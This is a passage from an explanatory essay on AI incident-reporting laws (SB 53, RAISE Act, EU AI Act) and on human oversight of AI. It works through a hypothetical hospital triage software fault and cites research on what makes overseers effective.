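| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury from such an incident | Developer tells a suitable authority | 24 hours | January 2026 |
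| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Developer tells the new state office | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Imminent risk of death or serious injury from such an incident | Developer tells a suitable authority | 24 hours | January 2027 |

### A triage system that misses urgent patients

Suppose that in 2029 a hospital in the EU uses software to rank emergency patients by urgency. The software first went on sale in late 2028, so the exemption for older designs does not apply. Fifty hospitals use it, each with 200 emergency patients a day. After an update, it ranks one patient in 1,000 dangerously low, or about one every five days at each hospital.

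| Day | Event | Duty under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A nurse finds a woman with chest pain near the bottom of the list and moves her up in time | The provider must have made the override possible. Nobody suffered serious harm, so the provider need not file an incident report |
| Tuesday | The hospital discusses whether the update is at fault | If it has reason to suspect an unacceptable risk, it must suspend the software and inform the provider and the authority |
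| Friday | The software is still in use. A man with sepsis waits three hours and dies | Once it identifies the incident, the hospital must immediately tell the provider, then the authority. It now has strong reason to suspend the software |
| By the second Monday after the death | The provider investigates | It must report as soon as it suspects that the software caused the death, and within ten days at most |
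| Up to a week after the report | The authority assesses the case | It must take appropriate measures within seven days |

If the provider does not answer the hospital within 24 hours, the hospital has to take over the provider's reporting duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, which describes the Commission's draft guidance.

Tuesday's decision is the hardest, because one wrong ranking does not prove that the software is defective, and stopping it helps only if the replacement is better. If practised nurses working alone would rank one patient in 2,000 dangerously low, suspension would halve the number of dangerous errors. But if the nurses have lost practice, as Bainbridge warned, they might misjudge one patient in 500, and suspension would double the number. Stopping the software is therefore safe only if the hospital has enough practised staff.

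If one hospital suspends the software, it still ranks about ten people a day in total dangerously low at the other 49. Roughly 170 people would be affected if nothing changed until the provider had used its full ten days and the authority its full seven. The hospital's first message to the provider is therefore more urgent than the formal report, because the provider can withdraw the update everywhere the same day. The Act also requires a provider to correct, disable or recall a system immediately if it has reason to think the system doesn't comply with the Act. Keeping a copy of the faulty version would preserve the evidence.

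Triage software may also count as a medical device. In that case, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, for instance if the software illegally discriminated against women by ranking them too low. The provider would report the death under the EU's medical device rules, which also allow up to ten days.

California and New York law would probably not require a report of the same death, even if the software ran on a frontier model. A ranking error involves no stolen weights, deception or loss of control, and it is not among the listed causes of catastrophic risk.

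### Oversight by more than one person

The nurse in this example is only one of the people who oversee the software. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. People repeat this loop of watching, deciding and acting in at least three layers. The framework illustrates them with hospital software that looks for bleeding in head scans:

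- In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report before it does harm.
- In systemic oversight, a designer studies results from many patients and retrains the software if its accuracy declines.
- In compliance oversight, an officer uses patient reports to check that the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties, and can order retraining.

In the triage example, the nurse's layer isn't enough because a nurse who sees 40 patients a shift would encounter a dangerous ranking about once in 25 shifts, and would have little reason to suspect a new fault. The provider could learn of about 70 cases in a week if every hospital noticed and reported them. Reporting cases upward gives the other layers the information they need to correct the software for everyone.

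The Act supports this by requiring deployers to monitor their systems and, where relevant, inform providers. But its firm deadlines apply only after serious harm. A provider would find the triage fault sooner if hospitals also told it about near misses like Monday's, in a routine message that takes the nurse a few seconds to send.

### What makes an overseer effective

A person with the legal power to intervene may still be unable to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk reliably.

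The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the system's behavior or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applications it may be enough that staff can disregard a recommendation. A broken stop button gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option". The overseer also needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognize the risk and choose a remedy. Article 14 covers both conditions fairly directly.

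The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out. The dull monitoring work that Bainbridge described can undermine it. The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer must want to reduce the risk. A nurse whose manager judges her mainly by waiting times may hesitate to question a ranking that keeps the queue moving.

The law does less to secure these last two conditions. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time and protection from pressure, but the article sets no limit on workload, so a hospital could give a nurse a working override and good training but only ten seconds to check each patient.

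### Does a right to intervene protect anyone?

Critics argue that oversight rules can make matters worse. According to Sterz and colleagues, Ben Green examined 41 policy documents in 2022 and found little evidence that people can reliably supervise AI. Overseers may trust a system too much or too little. Bainbridge's irony also applies to AI, because companies use a system to avoid people's errors and then ask the same people to catch its mistakes.

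A rule that fails in this way can still make a poor system look acceptable. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. After Friday's death, the hospital could blame the nurse on duty for not overriding the ranking, although the fault lay in the update. Green would require evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

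One reply is that oversight sometimes works and better design can improve it. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. They also cite conformal prediction, a method that divides decisions between software and people. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The software decides alone if the set has one answer, and a person chooses from the set if it has several. On certain tasks, this was more accurate than letting people choose any answer. But the person cannot correct an error when the right answer is missing from the set, and the 99% holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, a condition that a faulty update could break.

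Another reply is that Article 14 particularly addresses risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management, so it does not depend on people catching everything. This is a good defence of the law as written, but it fails if a provider uses an overseer's presence to excuse an inaccurate system.

The most useful reply is to test whether the overseers can do their job. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that the triage software has an override and that the nurses have had training. An experiment could add invented patients with wrong rankings to a simulated shift and count how many of those rankings the nurses correct.

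The experiment would also have to count needless corrections. Suppose nurses catch 60% of the dangerous rankings and wrongly change 2% of the correct ones. Among 10,000 patients, they would correct six of the ten dangerous errors but make about 200 needless changes, some of which would delay other patients. The experiment would probably also overestimate how many errors nurses catch, since nurses who see several planted errors in one shift will be more alert than nurses who normally see one in 25 shifts. A hospital could reduce this problem by spreading a few test cases over many weeks. Most of the European standards for high-risk systems are still unfinished, so the standards bodies have time to include such tests before Article 14 first applies in December 2027.
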